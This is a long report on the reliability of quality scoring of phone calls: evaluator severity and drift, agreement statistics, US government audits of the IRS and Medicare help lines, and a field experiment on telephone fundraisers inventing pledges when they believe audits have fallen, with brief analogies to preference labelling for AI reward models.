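P is the chance of a pass, B the quality of the call, D the difficulty of the item and C the severity of the evaluator. The left-hand side is the log of the odds of a pass. For items with several possible marks, the model compares the chance of each mark with that of the mark below it and subtracts a further term, F, for the difficulty of that step.

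Suppose two evaluators score equally good calls on two items and pass these shares:

| | Gave the greeting | Showed empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 88% | 73% |
| Evaluator B | 73% | 50% |

The log odds of a pass are 2 on the greeting and 1 on empathy for evaluator A, and 1 and 0 for evaluator B. Empathy is one unit harder than the greeting for both evaluators, and B is one unit stricter than A on both items. If A had scored only greetings and B only empathy, the manager would have seen pass rates of 88% and 50% and could not have told how much of the gap was due to the evaluators. The model therefore needs evaluators' work to overlap, and *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity on Examination Scores* describes a certification exam that assigned judges in a linked network for this purpose.

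Reward models use the same formula, with different quantities in the gap. When one rater compares two answers, the rater's severity, C, cancels out.

The model measures each marker's severity relative to the other markers, so it misses any drift that they all share. In its basic form it also gives each marker a single severity, which can be too simple. Eckes applied the model to TestDaF, a test of German as a foreign language, and found that raters differed strongly in severity. They were fairly consistent overall, but much less consistent across rating criteria than across candidates. Similarly, a call evaluator might be strict about greetings and lenient about empathy, and an adjustment based on the evaluator's average severity would then be wrong for both items.

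Raters can differ in severity even when they have a scoring guide. Eckes (2020) had nine raters and an expert mark 200 candidates' short answers to a listening test as correct or incorrect. The raters differed significantly in severity, though less than raters of writing or speaking usually do.

### How much markers drift

Senior examiners in England felt that marking got worse as the deadline approached and more time passed since the standardisation meeting. Pinot de Moira, Massey and colleagues (2002), in *Marking consistency over time*, suspected that the checking procedure might create this impression. Late in the marking period, busy supervisors concentrate on the examiners who worry them most, so the checked work looks worse even if the average examiner has not changed. *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems* (Baird, Meadows and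 colleagues, 2017) reports that the 2002 study found very little change in accuracy between examiners' first and last samples.

Baird and colleagues also list six studies that found that raters' severity or accuracy was unstable, and suggest that small numbers of checks might explain some of the instability. A marker checked on five scripts may seem to drift when only the scripts have changed. The same problem would affect a call centre that re-scores one evaluation a year.

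Over longer periods, average drift can be small while individuals change a good deal. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, from the testing company Measurement Inc., describes an analysis across several rounds of a school test. Mathematics scoring stayed fairly stable, and markers became slightly stricter on short English answers. On essays, they became stricter on some qualities and more lenient on others. These changes moved students' final scores by less than one point on scales spanning more than 400 points. In contrast, *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the markers of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that individual markers' severity and consistency were not stable, so one year's results were a poor guide to the next year's.

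The two findings are compatible because changes in different directions partly cancel out when scores are added together. An agent is less protected from these changes than a student, since the result of a single call may depend on one evaluator and one item. So a call centre cannot assume that an evaluator who passed a calibration test last year still applies the standard the same way.

### Reliability on recorded calls

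Danieli, Balamurali and colleagues, in *Summarizing Behaviour* (2016), measured agreement on real calls. Eight quality supervisors from one of Europe's largest call-centre companies took part. Five scored 300 Italian calls to a computer help desk, and three scored 288 French calls to the Paris transport authority. For each item they chose pass, fail or not applicable. The Italian group worked in two batches, the second under stricter conditions. Kappa varied enormously between items:

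| Item | French calls | Italian calls, second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the opening procedure | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Follows the closing script | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Is polite and proactive | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Is able to listen | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Listens actively and asks relevant questions | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Uses positive words | −0.13 | 0.15 |

The contrast between procedure and manner is less clear than it looks, because the high agreement figures come from items that few or no calls failed. By majority vote, the supervisors passed 294 Italian calls on the closing script, marked the item as not applicable in six, and failed none. The kappa of 0.94 therefore mostly shows that they agreed on when the item applied, and is little evidence that they could recognise a bad closing. The perfect agreement on the French opening procedure rests on only two failed calls.

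The rarity of failures partly explains some of the low figures, but not the one for positive words on the French calls. Failures were common there, with a majority verdict of pass on 154 calls, fail on 67 and not applicable on 67, yet the supervisors agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. Danieli and colleagues note that agents seldom use very positive or very negative words, so each supervisor has to decide what counts. They recommend splitting items that ask about several things, such as one that covers both listening actively and asking relevant questions. Services Australia's question with eight criteria also combines several things.

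Two of the raters also re-scored 60 calls each without seeing their earlier answers. Their self-consistency, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.93 for calls they had scored up to about 40 days before and 0.80 for those from 41 to 90 days before. The drop could reflect drift, fading memory of the first answers, or the different calls in each group. High consistency is also easier to reach when nearly every answer is a pass. Still, the results fit the idea that supervisors have fairly stable but differing personal standards, and that calibration could correct those differences.

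Supervisors at the University of Wisconsin Survey Center monitor telephone interviewers in much the same way. Klein's *Inter-Rater Reliability Training Exercises for CATI Supervisors* describes a quarterly programme for 15 raters, who score interviewers from unacceptable to excellent on criteria such as reading each question word for word. The raters first score a benchmark interview alone. They then discuss a recording as a group, monitor live interviews in pairs, and finish with a second benchmark to see whether agreement has improved.

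This design could produce the before-and-after figures that call centres lack, but Klein reports only that supervisors liked the programme. Without a group that skips the exercises, any change between the two benchmarks could also come from practice or from a difference between the interviews. Klein notes that group sessions can inhibit some participants, and that people working in pairs may come to agree with each other but not with everyone else.

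### Better judgement or deference

Raters can agree more after a session either because they judge better or because they have learned to follow someone. In the earlier example of three raters who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time, and any two raters agree 68% of the time. If two of them start to copy the third, agreement rises to 100% but the majority is right only 80% of the time, so a manager who tracked only agreement would wrongly conclude that the session had worked.

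Baird and colleagues analysed exam records that suggest something like this happens in real groups. The records covered 567 examiners in 110 teams of about five, each led by a supervisor. Every team trained on scripts that the principal examiner had already marked, and the researchers compared each examiner with that official standard. The team accounted for 16% of the variation in accuracy that the type of mark scheme did not explain, and the individual examiner accounted for only 6%. Most of the rest was unsystematic.

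The researchers conclude that discussion produced local standards, even when the correct marks were available. They used ordinary exam records and did not assign people to teams at random, so members of a team may have been alike before they met. But the finding fits Vander Well's complaint that the loudest people decide the marks. It also means that measuring agreement within one team can make calibration look better than it is. If one team learns to require an apology on every returned call and another learns not to, the members of each team will agree with one another, but an agent's score will depend on which team scores the call.

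Checkers also defer to the marks they are checking. The supervisors in the same records re-marked some scripts with the examiner's marks in view, and the typical gap between the two sets of marks was smaller than on scripts with the principal examiner's marks. It was 1.0% of the maximum mark instead of 1.4% for subjects with detailed mark schemes, and 2.0% instead of 2.7% for subjects marked on overall impression. Baird and colleagues attribute this to the visible marks, and cite earlier experiments in which hiding the first mark reduced agreement. A call centre that has a second person re-score an evaluation should therefore hide the first score from them.

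Following the expert is harder to detect, because nearly all these studies define accuracy as closeness to an expert's score. A rater who has learned to predict the expert therefore counts as just as accurate as one who has learned to recognise good work. In the experiment by Raikes and colleagues, examiners improved on untaught questions, which suggests that they did more than memorise particular marks, but they could have picked up the team leader's general tastes. McCusker and Hauenstein's result is more troubling for calibration, because the content of their training raised agreement but not accuracy.

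To tell whether training improved evaluators' judgement or only taught them to defer to the expert, a call centre would need to compare their scores with results the expert did not decide. For an item on accurate information, it could check whether the agent quoted the right benefit rate, and for an item on solving the problem, whether the caller had to ring again. If training made evaluators agree more but their scores predicted these results no better than before, they would probably have learned only what the expert likes. There is no such record for empathy, where the nearest outside check is the caller's own opinion.

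## Public audits of call scoring at US government agencies

An outsider can look up the right answer to many questions about tax or benefits, so auditors can check whether evaluators score calls correctly as well as whether they agree with one another. US government auditors have examined the scoring at two large telephone services, the tax lines of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Medicare help line. The IRS has changed its scoring method several times since the 1980s, and its staff have described the faults of each method.

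### How the IRS changed its method

At first, IRS managers sat beside agents and listened to selected calls. Rosage explains in *The Evolution of IRS Telephone Quality Measures* that managers wanted material for staff appraisals, not a measure of the whole service. Agents could be more polite or research questions more thoroughly than usual with a manager beside them. The managers were also judging their own staff, and standards varied by manager and site.

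The IRS then installed equipment that let managers listen from their offices without alerting the agent. Agents could no longer adjust their behaviour when they were monitored, but managers were still judging their own staff. The managers' accuracy scores were generally very high and conflicted with those of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Rosage takes the conflict as further evidence that local managers were not impartial. That is plausible, but without figures it is hard to rule out that GAO heard different calls or applied a stricter standard.

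In 1988 the IRS added test calls, in which a central group of evaluators phoned the tax-law line, asked made-up questions and rated the answers. The evaluators all received the same training and met regularly to discuss how to rate calls consistently. Test calls resemble golden questions because the evaluator knows the right answer in advance.

But the evaluators could test only questions about tax law. Most other calls concern the caller's own account, and an agent can't answer those without a real taxpayer's identity and records. Cecco and Hoopengardner (2002) add in *How the Quality of Responses the IRS Provides to Taxpayer Inquiries* that invented questions are not a random sample of real ones, which made it difficult to estimate an accuracy rate and its margin of error. Agents also learned to recognise the test calls, even though the IRS changed the questions from time to time, so they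 could perform better on those calls, just as they could when the manager sat beside them.

In 1997 the IRS opened a central review site in Philadelphia, where evaluators listened remotely to real calls at any of the agency's call sites. Agents knew that an evaluator might be listening to any call, but they didn't know which calls were being reviewed. The site began with eight evaluators, who reviewed only tax-law calls. By 2004 it had more than 50 and covered most kinds of call.

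Evaluators who listened live spent much of their time on silent lines or on hold with callers. No evaluators worked between midnight and 2 a.m., although the lines were open, so just under 3% of calls had no chance of selection. If an agent transferred a caller to another site, the evaluator lost the call and never learned whether the caller got the right answer. The evaluator's notes were the only record of what the caller and agent had said.

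Recording solved most of these problems. The IRS had long regarded it as an invasion of taxpayers' privacy, but by 2004 it was testing recording at some sites and planned to extend it to all of them. Evaluators no longer had to wait, and they could replay an unclear passage or pass a difficult call to a colleague who knew the subject better. They could also join the parts of a transferred call.

Each change fixed a fault the IRS had noticed, but the record does not show how much each one improved the scoring. In 1997, for example, the agency changed the evaluators, the sample and the scoring form at about the same time. If scores fell afterwards, the cause could have been impartial evaluators, a fairer choice of calls or a harsher form.

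### Sampling, consistency and rebuttals

Central review prevents people with a stake in the result from choosing which calls are scored. According to Cecco and Hoopengardner, the agency's statisticians wrote two sampling plans a year, one for the tax-filing season and one for the rest of the year. Each plan specified which site and which type of call each evaluator should monitor.

In the 2005 fiscal year, IRS evaluators scored 32,527 of about 26 million account calls, or one in 800, according to *Data Used to Report Toll-Free Telephone Quality Are Reliable* (2006), an audit by the IRS's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. That sample is ample for estimating a national accuracy rate but far too small to judge any one agent.

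The IRS's manual on quality review, *Embedded Quality (EQ) Program for Accounts Management*, forbids managers to use the national scores to evaluate individuals. Managers and local evaluators score separate calls for appraisals, and the database keeps the two sets of results apart. An agent therefore has little personal reason to game the national score, and a central evaluator who marks an error does not put anyone's pay at risk. Call sites still care about the score because it reflects on them.

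The IRS gives evaluators a common form and regular consistency training. Rosage credits these with reducing inconsistency but gives no figures for agreement before and after, which are also missing for commercial calibration sessions.

Call sites can also challenge a score through a formal rebuttal. When evaluators listened live, disputes had to be settled from the evaluator's notes and could go on indefinitely. At the sites that tested recording, managers could listen to the call themselves and dropped the challenge if they agreed with the evaluator, and the number of rebuttals fell. The IRS manual now also gives sites two days to question the scoring before filing a formal rebuttal.

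Rebuttals can make individual scores fairer but inflate the overall accuracy rate. Call sites have good reason to contest errors that evaluators wrongly marked, but no reason to report errors that evaluators missed. If evaluators wrongly fail three calls in every hundred and wrongly pass another three, the mistakes cancel out and the reported accuracy rate is correct. If the sites then get all three wrong failures overturned, half as many calls have the wrong score, but the reported rate is three percentage points too high. Evaluators who are tired of rebuttals may also start to let doubtful cases pass.

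The same could happen in preference labelling if raters can appeal against failed golden questions. Raters will appeal when an error in the answer key counts against them, but they probably won't report an error that happens to match their answer.

### One set of calls, two accuracy rates

Until the 2004 fiscal year, the IRS failed the whole call if the agent missed any one item on the scorecard. Cecco and Hoopengardner give the example of an agent who helps a caller for 45 minutes and makes a minor mistake at the end, for which the evaluator had to mark the entire call "inaccurate". A call also failed if the agent answered correctly but forgot to give an identification number.

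The IRS replaced this single result with five scores. Customer accuracy measures only whether the caller got the right answer. The other four cover tax regulations, internal procedures, timeliness and professionalism, and each is the percentage of applicable items that the agent got right. COPC similarly uses critical errors to separate serious faults from minor ones.

Rosage reports the accuracy rate for 2003 under both rules:

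| Calls in fiscal year 2003 | Every item must be right | Only the answer must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Tax law | 80.10% | 81.97% |
| Accounts | 68.43% | 88.15% |

The rate for account calls rose by almost 20 points, although the agents had done nothing differently. Agents had given the right answer in more than 60% of the account calls that failed under the old rule, compared with about 9% of the tax-law calls that failed.

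The difference arises because account calls usually require many more internal procedures, and an agent can make a mistake in each one. If an agent completes each step correctly 97% of the time, 97% of one-step calls will be free of procedural mistakes, but only 78% of eight-step calls will be (0.97 to the eighth power). The real figures are close to these. Among calls with the right answer, about 98% of tax-law calls and 78% of account calls also passed everything else. The old rule therefore made agents on the account lines look much worse than agents on the tax-law lines, even though the account agents gave the right answer more often.

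This is a clear case of scorecard drift. Anyone who compared the published rate for 2003 with a rate under the new rule would have seen a large improvement that no caller experienced. The IRS could measure how much the rule change altered the rate because it scored one year's calls under both rules. A developer who rewrites the guidelines for preference raters could do the same by having raters label a set of old comparisons under the new guidelines.

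The new customer accuracy score is a better measure of whether callers get correct answers, but it leaves out other kinds of error. An agent who answers correctly without properly checking the caller's identity may lose no points, even though the mistake could expose someone's tax records. The IRS reports the regulatory and procedural scores only internally, so Congress does not see them.

Under the IRS manual, evaluators also mark one error for each wrong decision and then judge the rest of the call by the path the agent took. This keeps an agent from losing five or six items over a single misunderstanding. An agent who misunderstands the question but handles the wrong problem flawlessly can therefore score well on procedure. On a scorecard with a single total, those points could make up for the wrong answer, but the IRS never combines the five scores.

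### Audits of the evaluators

TIGTA checked the central evaluators' work in 2005 and 2006. It compared 114 scoring records with the evaluators' written transcripts of the calls and found that the transcripts supported the overall result in 105 (92%). In two of the other nine, the evaluator missed a wrong answer. Four transcripts contained too little information to tell whether the agent had answered properly, and three showed agents who followed the rules but could have given better service. Only 83 records were free of all errors, including smaller ones such as a wrong entry for the type of call.

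The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the auditors had no access to recordings. They relied on notes by the person who had scored the call, so they mostly tested whether evaluators' scores followed from their own notes. If an evaluator misheard the agent, wrote down the wrong thing and scored the call to match, the auditors would have counted the record as supported.

The notes also varied widely. Some evaluators wrote down almost every detail, others only what they thought significant, and some wrote nothing until the call was over. The auditors had drawn 250 records at random, but they did not review them in the order of selection and stopped after 114. The result therefore can't serve as an estimate for all calls.

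TIGTA also warned that the move to recordings could make the scores impossible to audit. The IRS planned to stop keeping transcripts and to erase most recordings within six months. The scoring records, which managers thought would be enough, show only what the evaluator decided. Under the 2023 IRS manual, the system keeps a recording for 18 months if someone has evaluated it and for 60 days otherwise. Preference data are easier to audit because the prompt and both answers usually survive, so a second rater can judge exactly what the first one saw.

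A later audit covered calls from early 2018, by which time the IRS was recording them. TIGTA's *Telephone Performance Measures Do Not Provide an Accurate Assessment* (2019) reports that evaluators misjudged the accuracy of 8 of 111 tax-law calls and 5 of 116 account calls, each time by missing an agent's error.

The evaluators and the auditors thus agreed on 93% of tax-law calls and 96% of account calls. But wrong answers were rare, and the evaluators may have missed most of them. The IRS reported 95.3% accuracy on tax-law calls for that filing season, so evaluators had marked 4.7% of answers wrong. If they missed errors in a further 7.2% of calls, the true accuracy was about 88%, and they caught about 40% of the wrong answers. By the same calculation, they caught just under half on account calls. Kappa between evaluators and auditors would be about 0.53 for tax law and 0.62 for accounts.

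These estimates are rough because they rest on few misjudged calls. TIGTA was 90% confident that the share of misjudged tax-law calls lay between 3.7% and 12.5%. Within that range, evaluators could have caught from about a quarter to a little over half of the wrong answers. Even 3.7% is several times the margins of error the IRS gave for its accuracy rates in 2003, which were all below 0.7 points. Those margins account for chance in which calls were sampled, but not for evaluators' mistakes.

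All 13 mistakes favoured the agent. This is surprising because most calls are good, which gives evaluators many more chances to fail a good call than to pass a bad one. One-sided rebuttals would produce this pattern, because the call sites would already have removed most of the wrong failures. But the auditors may also have looked harder for missed errors than for invented ones.

The IRS did not accept all the findings, and some of the disagreement was about how to apply the scoring rule, not about what evaluators had heard. In one case, an agent failed to follow a required software tool that prompts for the facts needed to answer a tax question. TIGTA counted this as an accuracy error, but officials at the review site disagreed. TIGTA also wanted the IRS to remove a flowchart that told evaluators not to mark an accuracy error unless they definitely knew that it would affect the taxpayer.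 The IRS had separated accuracy from procedure in 2004, but fifteen years later it and TIGTA still disagreed about which errors belonged in each category.

The flowchart may also have made the standard more lenient. Under the rules described in the 2006 audit, an answer that directly conflicted with IRS guidelines counted as an error even if the evaluator could not show that it had harmed the caller. From fiscal year 2005 to 2018, reported accuracy rose from 89.0% to 95.4% on tax-law calls and from 91.5% to 96.1% on account calls. Agents may well have improved, but nobody can tell how much of the rise is scorecard drift without rescoring a set of old calls.

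The auditors found that in 35 of the 116 account calls, the agent had not checked whether the caller understood the answer or had more questions. IRS procedures had required this check since 2006. During the audit, the IRS relaxed the requirement, and it later explained that agents could skip the check when the caller clearly understood. Some calls that broke the original rule would therefore have complied with the relaxed one.

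TIGTA recommended that the IRS make sure its evaluators review calls properly. The IRS agreed and said it would continue to follow its existing procedures. The auditors replied that the evaluators had not been following them.

### The Medicare help line

For *Medicare* (2004), GAO auditors called the Medicare help line 420 times in July 2004, asking each of six common questions 70 times. They had settled in advance what a correct answer must include, and the Medicare agency, CMS, had confirmed the answers. Agents answered 61% of the calls accurately and 29% inaccurately. The other 10% went unanswered, mostly because the line cut the caller off or transferred them to a closed office.

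Accuracy depended heavily on the question. When callers asked whether someone with a certain kind of private insurance could have a Medicare drug discount card, 81% got the right answer, which was clearly stated in one of the agents' scripts. When they asked whether a woman with three sources of income qualified for a $600 credit, only 20% did. Agents needed a second script to learn that some income doesn't count, and most of them apparently never opened it. One agent misread a rule that wheelchair users need "trunk strength", meaning upper-body strength, and told the caller that Medicare required enough room in the trunk of the car.

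The help line's main contractor scored four calls a month for every agent, which was normal for the industry, but it sorted the results by agent rather than by question. Suppose 2% of all calls concerned the $600 credit. Each agent would have had about one such call scored a year, so even if most agents answered it wrongly, their individual scores would hardly drop. But the contractor scored about 7,350 calls in July 2004, and about 147 of them would have concerned the credit. At the error rate GAO found, agents would have answered about 116 of those wrongly. The contractor probably already had the evidence it needed, but it would have had to sort the results by question to see the problem.

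Coaching may help if one agent gets a question wrong, but when 79% of calls on a question receive the wrong answer, the script is more likely to be the cause than the agents. A labelling company that scores raters individually could likewise overlook a badly worded guideline that misleads nearly all of them on one kind of prompt.

CMS had found it useful to sort results by question in a smaller study. In April 2004, consultants made 49 test calls about the new drug card and a drug benefit due to start in 2006. Agents' accuracy ranged from 39% to 69% depending on the question, and many agents confused the card with the benefit. CMS added the word "card" or "benefit" to the script titles and improved the training. About three months later, a few agents were still confusing the two.

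In the same month as the consultants' study, routine monitoring put the help line's accuracy at about 94%. The evaluators were not necessarily careless, since they scored calls on every subject, including easy ones, while the consultants asked only about a new and confusing programme. The routine standard was also more lenient. An agent who gave correct but incomplete information could still meet expectations, and the checklist did not list what an accurate answer to each question had to contain.

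CMS objected to GAO counting incomplete answers as wrong. The objection could affect only two of the six questions, since the others each had a single required element. One of the two was whether Medicare pays for a power wheelchair, and the auditors required the agent to mention the patient's share of the cost, which was at least $1,000. A caller who hears only that Medicare pays may not expect that bill, so the stricter standard seems right.

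The 61% covers only six subjects, and callers ask about many more, so it does not estimate accuracy across the whole help line. Agents had little chance to learn to recognise the test calls, which used fictional names and were made over about three weeks. CMS and one contractor knew that tests were coming and had seen a list of 20 possible questions. If anyone warned the agents, the true accuracy on these questions would have been lower than 61%.

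Inspectors still use test contacts. *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they visited the agency's walk-in offices unannounced during the 2025 filing season. Staff gave them incorrect tax advice in nearly half of the visits, according to *IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers provided wrong answers* (Cohn, 2026). This is weak evidence about the telephone lines, where both the staff and the questions are different, but it shows how much a tester can learn by choosing the question.

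### Training and recurring faults

The Medicare audit cites the IRS as an example of how sorting errors by subject can improve accuracy. In 2001 the IRS's tax help line missed its accuracy goals. The IRS worked out which kinds of question its agents got wrong, trained the agents who most needed it, and had their managers certify them before the next busy season. It also made individual site managers responsible for particular subjects. Within a year, accuracy rose from 79% to 85% on tax law and from 88% to 91% on questions about individual returns, according to GAO.

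This is one of the few before-and-after comparisons in the public record, and the result is encouraging. But the IRS made all these changes at once, with no comparison group of agents. The questions and the staff may also have changed between the two years, and a service that attracts attention after a bad year will often do somewhat better the next year anyway. The figures are also hard to place in a longer series, because the 91% for 2002 is far above the 68.43% that the IRS recorded for account calls in 2003. Agents surely did not get that much worse in a year, so the two figures presumably measure different things.

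More recent evidence is less encouraging. For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors listened to 200 recordings from five telephone lines, made between February and May 2025. They judged that 52 callers, or 26%, did not receive good service. Nine of those calls had more than one fault:

| Fault | Instances |
|---|---|
| Call dropped, disconnected or not transferred | 22 |
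| Very long or repeated holds | 20 |
| Inaccurate information | 14 |
| Discourteous service, jargon or background noise | 7 |

The auditors took equal numbers of calls from two divisions of unequal size. When the results are weighted by the number of calls each division received, about 28% of calls had poor service. This is consistent with accuracy rates above 90%, because only 14 of the 200 calls contained inaccurate information. Not every fault was the agent's, since a failure in the telephone system can drop a call, and IRS managers often can't tell where the failure began.

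The IRS's own evaluators had already found much the same faults. Their annual reports from October 2020 to July 2025 repeatedly mention bad transfers, incomplete research and poor courtesy. The scoring evidently identified the problems, but they persisted. When an evaluator finds an error in an individual review, the agent's manager is supposed to assign a remedy, such as a video on how to calculate the amount a taxpayer owes. TIGTA found that the rules did not require anyone to check whether the agent had completed the remedy or whether it was adequate.

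IRS managers partly blame high staff turnover, which is reasonable because new agents may repeat the mistakes of those who left. The agency also shrank from about 102,000 employees to 74,000 during 2025, according to *IRS did better than expected in tax season after slashing staff* (Hussein, 2026), but those cuts can't explain faults that evaluators had been reporting since 2020. Staff who worked on the 2025 filing season also could not accept a buyout until after the April deadline, when the auditors' sample period was already two-thirds over.

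To distinguish turnover from weak coaching, the IRS would have to check whether agents repeated a mistake after being coached on it. If they did not, but new recruits made the same mistake, turnover would be the better explanation. National totals can't show this because they combine coached agents with new recruits.

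## Field experiments on cheating by monitored callers

Coaching can help agents who make honest mistakes, but it does little about agents who gain from breaking the rules, so a call centre has to rely on the chance of catching them. Two experiments with American telephone fundraisers tested how much cheating depends on that chance and on how the employer pays. The researchers could check afterwards whether the fundraisers' reports were true.

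### Inventing a pledge

*Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) studied a company that used 16 call centres to raise money for charities. It paid agents a base salary and a bonus that depended on how many pledges they won. Donors took weeks or months to send the money, and the company's computers could not link a payment to the agent who had won the pledge, so the company paid bonuses before the money arrived. An agent could therefore earn more by recording pledges that nobody had made.

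To limit this, the company phoned back a share of the supposed donors, usually within hours. It classed a pledge as suspicious if the number no longer worked, or if the person denied pledging or had only wanted information. If the donor had changed their mind, the company attributed it to bad luck. At the end of the week it told agents about their bad pledges and deducted these from their bonuses. A few suspicious pledges did not lead to heavy discipline, since some have innocent explanations, but an unusually large number could lead to dismissal. Agents knew that the company made call-backs but not what share of pledges it checked, which they could only guess from their deductions.

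Nagin and colleagues call an agent who weighs the gain from cheating against the risk a "rational cheater". In a slightly simplified form of their model, one more false pledge is worth it if

(1 − m) × b > d × q × r × (V − A) + k

On the left, m is the audit rate and b is the bonus for a pledge. On the right, r is the extra risk of dismissal from the false pledge, V is the value of keeping the job, and A is the value of the agent's best alternative. The chance that the agent would otherwise stay in the job is q, d is the weight the agent gives to the future, and k is the discomfort of cheating.

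The deduction alone deters nobody in this model. If a pledge earns $1 and the company checks 10% of pledges, a false one still brings in 90 cents on average, and an agent who gets caught loses only money that was never due. Only conscience or the risk of dismissal can restrain agents. An agent with a strong enough conscience (a large k) will not cheat however rarely the company checks. An impulsive agent, for whom d is close to zero, will not worry about a dismissal that may come weeks later. For everyone in between, the model predicts more cheating when the company checks less often, starting with the agents who have least to lose.

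### Real checks and visible checks

A company that checks fewer pledges will find fewer false ones, even if its agents are inventing more of them. This company wanted to check less because each call-back cost as much as the original call, and it had already cut the audit rate from 25% to 15% and then to 10%. In June 1994 it cut the rate to 5% at twelve call centres. At the other four it secretly raised the rate to 25%, but gave agents and their supervisors only a random portion of the results. Where it wanted agents to experience a 5% rate, for instance, it reported one in five of its call-backs.

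| Call centre | Real audit rate | Rate agents saw, weeks 60–67 | Rate agents saw, weeks 68–74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 2% | 0% |
| B | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| C | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| D | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Twelve others | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The researchers could therefore measure cheating equally well at all four call centres while the agents' impression of the checks varied. Supervisors did not know about the experiment either, so they had no reason to watch their staff more closely when they received fewer reports.

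### What happened when the reports stopped

On average, call-backs found about two suspicious pledges for every hundred verified. In weeks after agents had seen an audit rate of zero, there were three more per hundred than in weeks after they had seen a rate of 25%.

Smaller cuts had a less regular effect. Across all the call centres, the ratio was 0.019 higher after a 5% rate but only 0.006 higher after a 2% rate, although rational cheaters should cheat more at the lower rate. Most of the data on the 5% rate come from the twelve call centres that changed rates in the same week, so anything else that changed that summer would look like an effect of the audit rate. In the four experimental call centres alone, the increases were similar, at 0.008 and 0.006. The result for a zero rate comes from only two call centres, D at first and A later.

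Nagin and colleagues could also follow individuals. Just before the change they surveyed agents at the four call centres, and they matched 156 of them with the suspicious pledges that call-backs found in the next two weeks:

| Call centre | Rate agents saw | Agents | Suspicious pledges, week 61 | Suspicious pledges, week 62 | Agents whose number rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40 | 32 | 11 | 4 |
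| B | 5% | 50 | 41 | 54 | 11 |
| C | 10% | 27 | 17 | 28 | 9 |
| D | 0% | 39 | 81 | 124 | 16 |

Agents got their results at the end of the week, so they could first react in week 62. At D, where agents had just seen no deductions, suspicious pledges rose by half. The company had checked only a quarter of pledges, so the real number at D that week was probably close to 500, or about 13 per agent.

But D already had by far the most suspicious pledges in week 61, before its agents could have noticed anything. The number also rose by a larger percentage at C than at D, even though the visible rate at C had not changed. A third of the agents at C had more suspicious pledges than the week before, compared with 41% at D. D differed in how many false pledges some of its agents added.

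The best sign that this was cheating comes from agents whose earlier suspicious pledges had gone unreported. At D, agents with at least one such pledge in week 61 averaged 5.3 in week 62, while the rest averaged 0.7. Over the same two weeks, pledges that failed because donors changed their minds fell from 40 to 27, so it wasn't simply a bad week for fundraising.

Across the four call centres, each unreported suspicious pledge in week 61 preceded about 1.3 more in week 62. Over the whole experiment the figure was about 0.5. Nagin and colleagues think some agents reacted strongly as soon as they realised nobody was checking, and then learned nothing new from getting away with another false pledge.

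Agents' habits could produce much the same pattern. An agent who invents many pledges in one week will probably do so in the next, and at a call centre that reports nothing, every one of them counts as unreported. When the researchers compared each agent only with the same agent's other weeks, the figure fell from 0.5 to 0.15. They then used only the differences in unreported pledges that came from the company's choice of audit rates, which agents' habits could not have influenced, and got a figure between 0.7 and 0.8. This estimate is the most convincing, but the agents had chosen where to work, and with only four call centres, an event at one of them could have shifted the result.

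Many agents did not react at all. The median agent made almost no suspicious pledges, while an agent at the 95th percentile made between about three and ten in a week. Auditing every agent at the same rate therefore means mostly checking honest people. Services Australia scores more calls for agents who recently failed, which looks like a better use of checks as long as other agents are still checked sometimes.

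Cheating also seems to have raised agents' pay. Agents with one suspicious pledge in the week of the survey earned about $41 (roughly 5%) more a month than similar agents with none. Some of the difference may not come from cheating, though, because pushy agents may win more real pledges as well as more disputed ones.

### Job prospects and opinions of the employer

Agents who thought an equivalent job would be hard to find were less careful than those who thought it would be easy, the opposite of what the model predicts. Each unreported suspicious pledge was followed by 1.3 more suspicious pledges in the first group and 0.7 more in the second. Nagin and colleagues suggest that some agents may have had poor job prospects because of poor impulse control, but they call this highly speculative.

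Agents' opinions of their employer were more closely related to how they reacted to getting away with a suspicious pledge. The survey asked agents whether the company cared about them, took advantage of them, and was a good place to work. Among agents with a below-median opinion, each unreported suspicious pledge was followed by 1.6 more, compared with 0.9 among the rest. MIT Sloan Management Review's short summary, *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, reports this as 79% more bad calls by the agents with the lower opinion, but the 79% is the difference in how strongly the two groups reacted to getting away with a bad call.

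The agents gave their opinions before the reports stopped, so the experiment can't have changed those opinions. But the experiment did not vary how well the company treated agents. People who think badly of any employer may also cheat more readily, and in that case treating them better would change little. The finding makes fair treatment a plausible way to reduce cheating, but it would take another experiment to show that it works.

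### Comparing notes

An agent cannot easily tell a lower audit rate from a lucky week. Nagin and colleagues imagine an agent who wins 120 genuine pledges a week and invents four, at an audit rate of 10%. They assume that call-backs wrongly class 8% of genuine pledges as suspicious. Each genuine pledge then has a 0.8% chance of causing a deduction and each false one a 10% chance, so the chance of a week without any is

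0.992^120 × 0.9^4 ≈ 0.25

One caller's clean week doesn't prove that the checks have changed. But under the old checks, three colleagues would all have a clean week only about 1.6% of the time, so if they talked to each other, they could reasonably conclude that the checks had changed.

The 8% is hard to reconcile with the company's records, in which suspicious pledges, including any that agents had invented, came to about 2% of verified ones. If call-backs wrongly class only 2% of genuine pledges as suspicious, three colleagues would all have a week with no suspicious pledges about 14% of the time. Six colleagues would be nearly as sure as the three in the original calculation. The researchers' point stands, because six is still a small group for a call centre.

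Gossip can also help the company if some checks continue. At A, a visible rate of 2% meant that the company passed on about one result in twelve, so it would have reported two or three of the 32 suspicious pledges it found in week 61. Most agents would have had no deductions that week, but hearing about one colleague's deduction is enough to show them that somebody is still checking. This may help explain why A had no surge like the one at D. Nagin and colleagues also cite psychological research in which people exaggerate small risks but recognise a risk of zero.

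### Competing for a bonus

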